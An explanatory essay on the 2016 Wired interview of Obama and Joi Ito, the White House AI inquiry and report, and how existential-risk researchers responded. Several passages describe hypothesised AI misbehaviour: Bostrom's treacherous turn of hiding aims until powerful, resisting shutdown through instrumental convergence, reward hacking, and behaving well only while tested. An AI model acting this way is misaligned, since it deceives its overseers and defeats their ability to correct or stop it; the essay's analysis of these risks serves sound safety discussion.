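# The 2016 Wired interview with Barack Obama and Joi Ito on AI, and how people worried about existential risk responded

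## The argument over superintelligence and the White House inquiry, 2014 to mid-2016

In October 2016, *Wired* published a conversation about artificial intelligence (AI) between President Barack Obama, MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito, and the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich. Obama and Ito thought that a machine with the full range of human mental abilities was a long way off, and they gave priority to jobs, security, bias and public values. Some researchers and funders believed that such a machine could end in catastrophe, and that preventing this would take work well in advance. Both positions came out of an argument that had been public since 2014. The White House had spent the summer of 2016 gathering views on it.

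All AI built by then was narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task, such as playing Go, translating text or labelling photographs. Obama called this "specialized AI", and he called general AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), "generalized AI". *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House report by the National Science and Technology Council in October 2016, defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" at least as advanced as a person on every kind of cognitive task. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive abilities.

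In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He considered a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. The existential-risk camp of 2016 was a loose group of researchers, institutes and funders who disagreed on some things but thought superintelligence could be a permanent catastrophe and wanted early work on it. Other people put near-term concerns first. They focused on harms from AI already in use or soon to be, such as lost jobs, biased decisions, lost privacy and insecure systems.

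### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, while directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a *Financial Times* profile (Thornhill, 2016), the book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and Bill Gates recommended it. Most of the later dispute concerns individual steps in the book's central argument.

The argument starts from ability. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for an academic journal, lists the advantages that Bostrom saw in digital minds over biological ones: people can copy them, edit them, and add memory and processing power. Bostrom then modelled how quickly such a mind might improve:

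rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is. At first human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it. If recalcitrance then stays constant and the system's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort does, progress continues at a steady rate. Bostrom allowed for a slow rise, but he took a fast or moderate one seriously because a single project might then get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

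Bostrom made two claims about the goals a superintelligence would have. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's example is an agent as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count blades of grass. That combination would be odd in a human being, but it is not contradictory, so nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind. Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any task. A machine might therefore resist shutdown without any fear of death, because shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

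Trouble comes when the goal people wrote down is not quite the goal they had in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this mathematically in a passage that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the safety of advanced AI, quoted to the White House in 2016. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score. The solution may be very bad if people care about one of those variables, such as the safety of pedestrians when a delivery system is scored only on speed.

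Finally, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Bostrom (2014), in an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, imagined an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it does this best by being helpful, pleasant and profitable, and each improvement makes it more satisfactory. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. By then it may be too powerful to stop, and if not, it has a reason to hide the idea until it is. Bostrom called this switch the treacherous turn, and it is the part of the argument that most distinguishes AI from aircraft or power stations. Years of good behaviour in testing would look the same whether the machine shared its makers' aims or was not yet strong enough to act on different ones.

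None of this requires general AI to be near. Brundage complained that newspaper critics kept citing the limits of existing systems against Bostrom, when Bostrom's claim was that the safety problem might be hard enough to need decades of preparation. Bostrom was cautious about dates. Thornhill reports that he had cited one estimate by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. Bostrom told Thornhill that the case for starting work held whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent. But a small enough risk would lose out to other uses of the money unless the stakes were very high. Bostrom argued that they were, because extinction would also remove all the people who might have lived later, so in his view even a remote threat deserves resources. Readers who don't weigh future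 people in that way have less reason to agree.

The step about speed drew the most expert criticism. The economist Robin Hanson, as Brundage recounts, thought of intelligence as a collection of many separate mental tools with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that spending more money on a technology makes it advance faster and found surprisingly little, which weakens the idea that a burst of effort at the crossover point would produce a burst of intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit AI, as it does human intelligence. If they were right, superintelligence would arrive more gradually or not at all, and people would have more chances to correct their errors. These three objections do not refute the point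 about badly specified goals. *Review of SuperIntelligence*, an academic critique, disputed that point by denying that getting a machine to behave ethically is an especially difficult problem in AI research.

### Warnings, an open letter and ten million dollars

Most people heard about these ideas through celebrities. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) records that he was also increasingly in favour of some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. His phrase "summoning the demon" made the headlines, including Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself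 at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would leave people behind. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reported the views of Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter too expected full AI within a few decades, but was betting on a good outcome.

Critics stressed that Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers. The open letter of January 2015 was partly a response to that criticism. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit concerned with existential risks, issued it after a conference. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), listed more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included Russell, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, president of the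 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was mildly worded. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter itself does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so Bengio could sign it despite his doubts about an intelligence explosion, as could Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The signatures are good evidence that prominent researchers thought safety a proper subject of study, but not that they accepted Bostrom's scenario.

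Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk announced $10 million on 15 January, days after the letter, for research grants along the same lines. The Future of Life Institute was to administer the grants, the campaign said. According to Brundage, about $1.5 million of the money was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

### The White House inquiry

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer in the Obama administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced four public workshops and a new interagency group on AI. FedScoop, which covers technology in government, noted that the announcement followed a run of public comment about an apocalyptic threat from learning machines. Felten said little about such a threat. In the version Robohub published as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he wrote that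 existing AI was confined to narrow tasks and was nothing like general human intelligence. He named risks to jobs and the economy, raised safety and regulatory questions, and warned that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" as people came to rely on them for advice and for running machinery. Fortune (2016) highlighted the dangers of autonomous weapons and of machines displacing more workers.

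The workshop that New York University co-hosted on 7 July showed the near-term emphasis most clearly. Its organisers limited it to the next five to ten years and chose five themes: social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. This focus reflected a concern with how power was already being used, as officials and companies were starting to let software make consequential decisions about people in place of human bureaucracies. The National Science and Technology Council later connected that practice with worries about justice, fairness and accountability. Incomplete or faulty data could, for example, carry bias into policing, bail and sentencing. A person harmed by such a decision in 2016 had a complaint that did not depend on any forecast. That gives the near-term concerns an advantage over Bostrom's argument as a basis for policy, though it does not show that his argument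 is wrong.

The inquiry covered both. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted five workshops, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. The Pittsburgh workshop, on 28 June, dealt with safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person. OSTP also invited written responses of up to 2,000 words through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which appeared in the *Federal Register* on 27 June with a deadline of 22 July. The request listed eleven topics, including legal questions, the public good, training data, prizes, and "safety and control issues". OSTP received about 161 responses.

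### What the respondents asked for

MIRI later published extracts from the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI's staff picked passages about safety and long-term outcomes, so the collection covers that dispute well but doesn't show how much the other respondents cared about it.

Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, asked for nothing dramatic. He offered four research topics that he called "shovel ready":

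- Scalable oversight asks how a learning system can keep behaving as intended when feedback on its conduct becomes rare or stops. The aim is a system that works largely alone but acts as though someone were watching closely.
- Interruptibility is the off-switch problem: how to build a capable system that has no incentive to prevent people from stopping it. A system that learns to maximise future reward may find that an interruption costs it reward, and so learn to avoid interruptions. Bostrom's institute had just worked on this with DeepMind.
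- Reward hacking happens when a system satisfies the letter of its objective by a shortcut, for instance by causing problems so as to earn the reward for solving them.
- Value learning means inferring what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational and their behaviour is an imperfect guide to their wishes.

Two of the four, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Google and its sister company X both recommended the paper to the White House as a guide to making real products safer. X's example of reward hacking was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Much of the research the existential-risk camp wanted was therefore already accepted as useful engineering, regardless of people's views on superintelligence.

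MIRI's submission was more theoretical. Its executive director, Nate Soares, divided the research into three kinds: specifying goals that capture what the operators intend, making systems pursue those goals reliably and verifiably, and making systems that tolerate design errors. His example of the last was an objective that lets people shut an agent down without giving the agent any incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown. He also worried that developers afraid of losing a race would cut corners on safety, so he wanted governments, in the long term, to encourage collaboration between companies and between countries. But he advised against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and because AI research could save lives in the meantime. Bostrom had also told Thornhill in July that general regulation was premature, though he accepted a role for government in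 self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance. Both were more wary of regulation than Musk, who had called for oversight in 2014.

On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre argued that commercial success was drawing investment into making AI more capable, and that this cycle could leave work on safety, ethics and policy underfunded because it fell outside the focus of companies and many academic groups. He asked for more funding for a long list of topics, including ways to interpret what AI systems are doing and ways to keep them open to correction.

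The sceptics' objections differed. Stephen Smith, for AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that successes such as IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo had misled the public into thinking machines had general intelligence. Yet he too called safety research urgent, wanted funding for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and suggested that government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. Unlike Bostrom, he held that losing control of an AI is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so the field could borrow from existing safety practice. This is the most important disagreement, and it depends on the possibility of a treacherous turn. Engineers rarely have to assume that what they build will look for loopholes, but Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in his own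 response that developers of general AI would need the habits of computer security, where people assume an inventive adversary and search for ways it could get in.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, was blunter: "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He argued that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials should not speak as if it were known. This was fair advice on tone but a weaker reason to do nothing, since an unmeasured risk may still be large, and Hagemann himself quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's call to support safety research. The US Chamber of Commerce's submission, written by Tim Day, rested on a misreading. Day attributed fears of rogue AI to a belief that machines can become sentient, but Soares had expressly set "emergent consciousness" aside and worried about machines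 that pursue their programmed goals too well.

The National Science and Technology Council found a general consensus among the respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. Felten and Lyons (2016) released all the comments on 6 September and announced in the same notice a White House event on AI for October.

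## What Obama and Ito said, and the White House report of the same day

*Wired* put the interview online on Wednesday 12 October 2016, the day before the White House Frontiers Conference opened at Carnegie Mellon University. Obama, Ito and Dadich had met in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August, according to Futurism's *Obama*. The interview was for the magazine's November issue, which Obama guest-edited, and MIT News reported that he had picked Ito as his partner. Ito wanted the Media Lab to connect computer scientists with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and his main point to the president was that AI had become "a societal thing" as well as a technical one. Inside Privacy recorded that the White House also released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October, with a companion plan for federally funded research.

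### General AI: far off, but worth watching for

Dadich began by asking when Obama had known that the age of real AI had arrived. In the exchange, reprinted in Afflictor's *It Has Been Seeping Into Our Lives In All Sorts Of Ways* (2016), Obama answered that AI had been entering people's lives for some time without their noticing, partly because popular culture had led them to expect general AI. In the popular version, computers become smarter than people, conclude that "we're not all that useful", and drug them or put them in the Matrix. Talking to his top science advisers had given him the impression that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that". Crosbie noted in *Obama Reassures USA* that Obama still found the idea worth thinking about. Obama said it stretched the imagination and raised questions about choice and free will that also apply to narrow AI.

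In a passage that MIRI reproduced, Obama mentioned conversations with Elon Musk and said he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". He qualified the estimates with "if ever" because some people argued that the problem was much harder than it looked.

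How far away general AI is doesn't determine how much warning people will get. A technology fifty years away can still arrive abruptly. Obama's advisers had told him how far away they thought general AI was, but his confidence in later generations also depended on the signs being clear and appearing early enough for people to act on them.

Obama joked that there should be "somebody close to the power cord" in case an AI system went wrong. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* repeated this as advice. The joke assumes that the machine would let someone reach the cord, which research on the off-switch problem had called into question.

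Ito said that "a few people" thought general AI was close, and Splinter presented them as a small minority. Madanapalle (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, wrote that Ito himself believed general AI might arrive in as little as ten years. Splinter's version is more likely to be right, because it quotes him and he spoke elsewhere in the conversation of "science-fiction, generalized AI" as something other people were hoping for.

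### Jobs, values and public money

Obama thought most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job. They weren't "worrying about singularity", the point at which machines race far ahead of human intelligence. He called himself an optimist, since earlier technologies had created new jobs and raised living standards, but he suspected that this period was "slightly different" because AI could be applied to so many kinds of work. According to the highlights in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he expected highly skilled people to do very well by using machines to extend their reach. People in low-wage, low-skill work would become "more and more redundant", and those who kept their jobs might still see their wages held down.

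Obama responded by asking what society is willing to pay for. He told Dadich and Ito that as computers do more of the work, how much people earn depends less on how much they work. He gave teaching as an example of a job that is badly paid even though it is hard for both people and computers, and he wanted society to reconsider what it pays for teaching and for the work of nurses, carers, stay-at-home parents and artists. He spoke of "redesigning the social compact" and alluded to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but did not endorse it.

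The official report was more cautious. The National Science and Technology Council expected automation to hit lower-wage jobs hardest and possibly to widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers, but it left the remedies to a separate study. The White House published that study, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, on 20 December 2016, a month before Obama left office. It called for "aggressive policy action" to help the Americans who would lose out. So the administration was prepared to plan around a forecast about work, where it could draw on earlier waves of automation.

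On values, Obama used an example Ito had once given him over lunch, in which a self-driving car can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the car should do, and Obama asked "who's setting up those rules?" Ito preferred to talk about extended intelligence, meaning machine learning that adds to human abilities. The National Science and Technology Council gave a good example of this from a study of lymph node images. An AI system misjudged the presence of cancer in 7.5 per cent of cases and a pathologist in 3.5 per cent, but the two together were wrong in only 0.5 per cent.

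Ito was also worried about who was building AI. He described them as a "predominately male gang of kids, mostly white", more comfortable talking to computers than to people. Many of them, he said, felt that if they could only make general AI, nobody would have to bother with "all the messy stuff like politics and society", because the machines would work it out. Obama agreed, and had his own doubts about tidy solutions. SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence* quotes him as saying that human "kinks" produce art and inventions, and that perfect systems are static. Ito was criticizing enthusiasts for general AI, but he and Bostrom both denied that a sufficiently clever machine would sort out human values by itself.

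Figures from the National Science and Technology Council support part of what Ito said. Women made up 18 per cent of computer science graduates, down from 37 per cent in 1984, and 13.7 per cent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences of 2015. But the council also described how bias can arise no matter who writes the code. The researcher Moritz Hardt had imagined a model that learns to tell real names from false ones. False names are often fanciful, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once in its data. If a small ethnic group uses its own set of first names, more of those names will appear only once, and the model will wrongly flag more of the group's members. Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the data represent the population accurately. A more diverse team might think to look for the problem, but it would still have to test for it.

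Obama wanted government to regulate with "a relatively light touch" at first, while investing heavily in research, and to get more involved as products matured. He said the rules should then reflect a broad set of values, or they might put some groups at a disadvantage. He argued for public funding on the same grounds. Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development* quotes his comparison with the space programme, which had cost half a per cent of GDP, or about $80 billion a year in 2016 money. He put federal spending on AI at "probably less than a billion", but Tech.co noted that the government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified research alone in 2015. Matching the space programme would have meant spending about seventy times that amount, but the official report recommended only a "steady increase".

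Obama argued that if government did not help to pay, Ito's questions about values might be lost or go without proper debate. Ito observed that most of the billion-dollar laboratories were now run by businesses. Public money doesn't guarantee public values unless it comes with conditions, and the National Science and Technology Council proposed one. It wanted federal agencies to review their grants to state and local governments, so that any AI bought with the money to make important decisions about individuals would be reasonably transparent and backed by evidence that it was fair and effective.

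### Serious harm without general AI

The most alarming example in the interview involved a narrow system. Uproxx quotes Obama imagining an algorithm with the instruction "Go penetrate the nuclear codes and figure out how to launch some missiles." If that was its only job, and it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". Such a program would need to be good at breaking into computers and to get better with practice, but it would not need wider abilities or goals of its own. The danger comes from its owner, because the program does exactly what the owner intended, unlike the machines in Bostrom's argument.

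Wccftech's *Barrack Obama’s Insightful Discussion With Joi Ito Brings A Whole New Light* summarises a similar financial scenario from the same conversation, in which one person obtains an algorithm that ensures success and brings down the stock market. It also quotes Obama saying that "the line between offense and defense is pretty blurred". The remark fits software security well, because a program that finds flaws to repair them could also find flaws to exploit them. In August 2016, the month of the interview, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between automated systems built to find and patch such flaws before an attacker could use them.

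So Obama told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", but to worry about hostile states and other groups getting into computer systems. He saw this as ordinary cybersecurity against better-equipped opponents. In a video clip described in Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016), he said the vulnerability of many systems was "gonna be coming around pretty quick".

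Obama thought the way countries deal with pandemics could help with cybersecurity and "the AI threats", in a passage reproduced by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016) in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*. He said people usually think of security as armour or walls, but a computer worm needs only one vulnerable system to get in, much as an airborne flu will cross any border. For pandemics, he said, countries build public health systems everywhere, set triggers that warn them when something is emerging, and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

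Obama's comparison works for attacks that start small and spread, since defenders can learn from the first victims and protect everyone else. It works less well for his missile example, where the first successful attack might be the catastrophe. The same would be true of a treacherous turn, if one is possible. His model therefore also needs walls, at least around the few systems where a single breach could be catastrophic.

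### The official version

The White House report put the interview's main forecast more formally. In its covering letter, John Holdren, the president's assistant for science and technology, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. In the body of the report, the National Science and Technology Council endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It did so because decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general AI had made little headway. The leading researchers whom officials consulted were optimistic about rapid progress in AI but saw no clear path to general AI.

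The council described a scenario in which AI systems design better ones until people lose control, with extinction as the worst outcome. It doubted that such explosive growth was likely, or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after passing the human level. It concluded that concern about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", and argued that the government's best policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended preparing for speculative risks by dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and by funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It considered some attention to harmful superintelligence prudent, but said the issue should not be "the main driver of public policy".

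The forecasts in the report are less settled than this suggests. The council cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which 80 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI eventually and half thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Holdren and Smith thought it very unlikely before 2036. Someone could hold both views, but only by assigning most of the 50 per cent to the four years in between. The officials were probably more sceptical than half of the researchers surveyed. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", and elsewhere in the report gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.

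The council had grounds for scepticism. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had found that most of them put general AI within the next 20 years, whenever they were made. The AI pioneer Herb Simon said in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. This record is a good reason not to take a 20-year forecast of general AI on trust. But the council also cited a large study of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Holdren and Smith were looking 20 years ahead, so their forecast deserves the same caution.

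Because predicted dates were so unreliable, the National Science and Technology Council proposed watching for milestones, as Obama had suggested. Officials had asked researchers how they would recognise that general AI was approaching. Some said one system would handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, and the report's example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected separate AI methods to merge, so that a single method could do what had previously taken several. A third group pointed to progress on particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one area to another. For instance, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much faster.

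The council recommended that its AI subcommittee track these milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone seemed near. Most basic research was still public in 2016, but the council recognised that competition might push commercial laboratories towards secrecy, which would make monitoring harder.

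### When the same policies are enough

The claim that policy should be almost the same whoever is right about superintelligence is the report's most important argument, because it would let officials set that dispute aside. It had support in 2016, since Bostrom's requests to the White House overlapped with Google's. If the people most afraid of superintelligence and the people selling software want similar things, a government can reasonably start with those.

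But people who want the same kinds of policy can still disagree about how much of each they want. Some research, such as work on machines that might hide their aims, is worth much more if superintelligence is a real danger. How much to spend on it depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be, which the council hoped to leave open. The report called for research on managing long-term challenges but gave no figure, so an official could have followed the recommendation by spending a hundred million dollars or almost nothing.

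The argument also holds only if solutions to present problems carry over to later ones. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best available protection against unintended outcomes was to list the bad things a system might do and test extensively for each of them. That is sound advice for a system that mislabels photographs, but it would offer little protection against one that behaves well because it is being tested. The methods carry over if Stephen Smith of AAAI was right about AI safety, but if Bostrom was right, some of the necessary work has no present-day equivalent.

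The speed of AI progress is the clearest case in which the best policy does depend on whether fears of superintelligence are justified. The National Science and Technology Council wanted more money for AI research partly to speed up progress, and it quoted Jason Furman, chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress is mostly a benefit if the fears are mistaken, but if they are justified, it leaves less time to solve the safety problem, unless work on safety speeds up as well.

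Finally, the council limited its claim to the near and medium term, so someone would have to notice when that period was ending. The milestones were meant to help with this, but the report did not estimate how long before general AI any of them would appear. A housecleaning robot might appear two years before general AI or thirty. If safety research needed decades, as Bostrom thought it might, a government that waited for the robot before starting that research could be too late, even if it noticed the milestone immediately.

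## How the existential-risk camp responded, 2016 to 2018

MIRI responded to the interview and the White House report in one post on 20 October 2016, and was pleased with both. It called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". It quoted the council's statement that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, and Obama's remark that later generations would see general AI coming, without disputing either. In its November newsletter, MIRI listed the attention from Obama and the report as "a major development".

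The response was mild, given that the government had just declined to make superintelligence a priority. But MIRI had received much of what it asked for that summer. It had wanted technical research and no broad regulation, and the council backed long-term research and recorded a consensus against broad regulation. As MIRI pointed out, officials also discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited a MIRI paper on famous AI predictions.

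The field was also small and short of money, so recognition mattered. The newsletter that reported the "major development" opened with the news that MIRI had missed its first fundraising goal and needed another $160,000 within a month to carry out its plans for 2017. The grants programme that Musk's donation had made possible had awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). The institute believed that the White House had helped make AI safety a more mainstream research topic by citing the institute's open letters. Graduate students choosing a topic, and professors deciding whether to supervise them, could now point to a government report that treated AI safety as a serious subject.

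Richard Mallah, who directed the Future of Life Institute's AI projects, gave a slightly more positive account of the White House's position than the text supported. In the institute's year-end podcast, *FLI 2016* (2016), he conceded that the White House had concentrated on near-term safety. But he said it had also noted that concerns such as superintelligence were "not necessarily unreasonable for later this century", and he was glad that it supported safety work that could scale. The council had called the long-term risks speculative and had not specified an amount of funding for the research. Mallah and MIRI were both addressing their own supporters, who would have wanted good news.

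Bostrom does not appear to have published a direct reply. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions Obama's discussion of Bostrom's work only as an example of press coverage, in a year with about 2,500 media mentions. The institute's plans differed in emphasis from Obama's remarks. He had spoken of three to five decades, while the institute intended to do more research on scenarios in which AI arrives "unexpectedly soon".

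### Hibbard's complaint

Bill Hibbard, who had argued for public control of AI since his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was less pleased with the White House report, which said that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he thought the right comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen the smaller comparison to avoid alarming the public.

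Unlike Bostrom, he feared a harm that could come from machines that obeyed their owners. Human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, he wrote, but artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. If wealth came to depend on intelligence, and intelligence on the size of brain a person could afford, the rich would buy more intelligence and use it to get richer. Ordinary people would eventually be unable to understand the languages the most intelligent minds used to discuss policy.

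Hibbard therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. The council had proposed transparency mainly for systems that state and local governments bought with federal money, which would have left out private laboratories. Hibbard anticipated the objection that publishing methods would help criminals. He answered that respectable firms also hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen had done with its emissions, and that governments should look for powerful AI systems as they already look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

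Hibbard was more certain about the future than his evidence allowed. He reasoned that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will "inevitably" produce something as good or better. The physical basis is a reason to think such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show whether or when anyone will build one. His case for disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on that forecast. The council wanted companies to tell the government when a milestone seemed near, but the government will hear late if companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

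### Musk's account of his meeting with Obama

Obama mentioned in the interview that he had spoken to Musk. Most of what is publicly known about their conversation comes from Musk, who described it years later. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Isaacson (2023) dates a one-on-one meeting to May 2015 and writes that Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it", but concluded that the president would not do anything about it. According to Isaacson, Musk then turned to Sam Altman, with whom he founded OpenAI.

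Musk had told part of the story that April, in a tweet quoted in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (Mollman, 2023). He said he used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman mentions a dinner the two men had in San Francisco in February 2015, which may have been a separate occasion.

Musk gave an earlier version in September 2018, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Sportskeeda quotes him as saying he met Obama "just for one reason" and that Obama "certainly listened". He had also warned Congress and a meeting of the 50 state governors. But in the same conversation, according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga*, he called his efforts to slow down and regulate AI "futile" and said that "nobody listened", presumably meaning that nobody acted.

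Obama plausibly understood the argument and ranked it below other concerns, since he does much the same in the interview. None of these accounts includes his side or shows whether the meeting was connected to the inquiry the White House opened a year later. Musk and MIRI judged the administration so differently partly because MIRI had asked for research and attention, while Musk had asked for a regulator.

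### Whether distance is a reason to wait

The camp's best arguments against Obama's position appeared in work that was not about the interview. Obama was not yet worried about machines taking over, mainly because he thought general AI was far off. A few weeks earlier, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had made a stronger claim from the same premise in an *MIT Technology Review* article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Its evidence was a survey asking AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive.

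The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) reports that 67.5 per cent of Etzioni's respondents chose "more than 25 years" for the arrival of superintelligence. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that these respondents saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell add that 75 per cent could be said to think superintelligence inevitable, which implies that 7.5 per cent expected it within 25 years and a quarter thought it would never arrive.

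Russell, who objected to Etzioni's conclusion, had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years." Bostrom also thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would do harm, so his reasoning would wrongly count both men as unconcerned about the danger.

Bostrom had asked about harm in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Dafoe and Russell are right that this undercuts Etzioni's headline. But the figure combines the two outcomes, so we can't tell from it how many of these researchers feared extinction. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and those who worried about AI may have been more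 likely to do so.

The two authors then asked whether we should ignore a catastrophe because most experts put it more than 25 years away. By that reasoning, they wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They recalled that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

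Etzioni sent a conciliatory reply on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still held that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said his article had offered some. He also thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, a worry the White House report had "allayed to some extent". On the substance he said only that "time will tell".

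Dafoe and Russell have the better argument about the survey. It is harder to say whether people should have started work in 2016, because that depends on how long the work would take and how much time was left. If general AI was 40 years away, the safety problem could reasonably have been left to Obama's children if it would take ten years to solve, but not if it would take 40. The climate comparison also leaves out a reason to wait. Climate scientists in 2016 could measure what worried them, but safety researchers had to guess how general AI would work, so some of their work might turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine.

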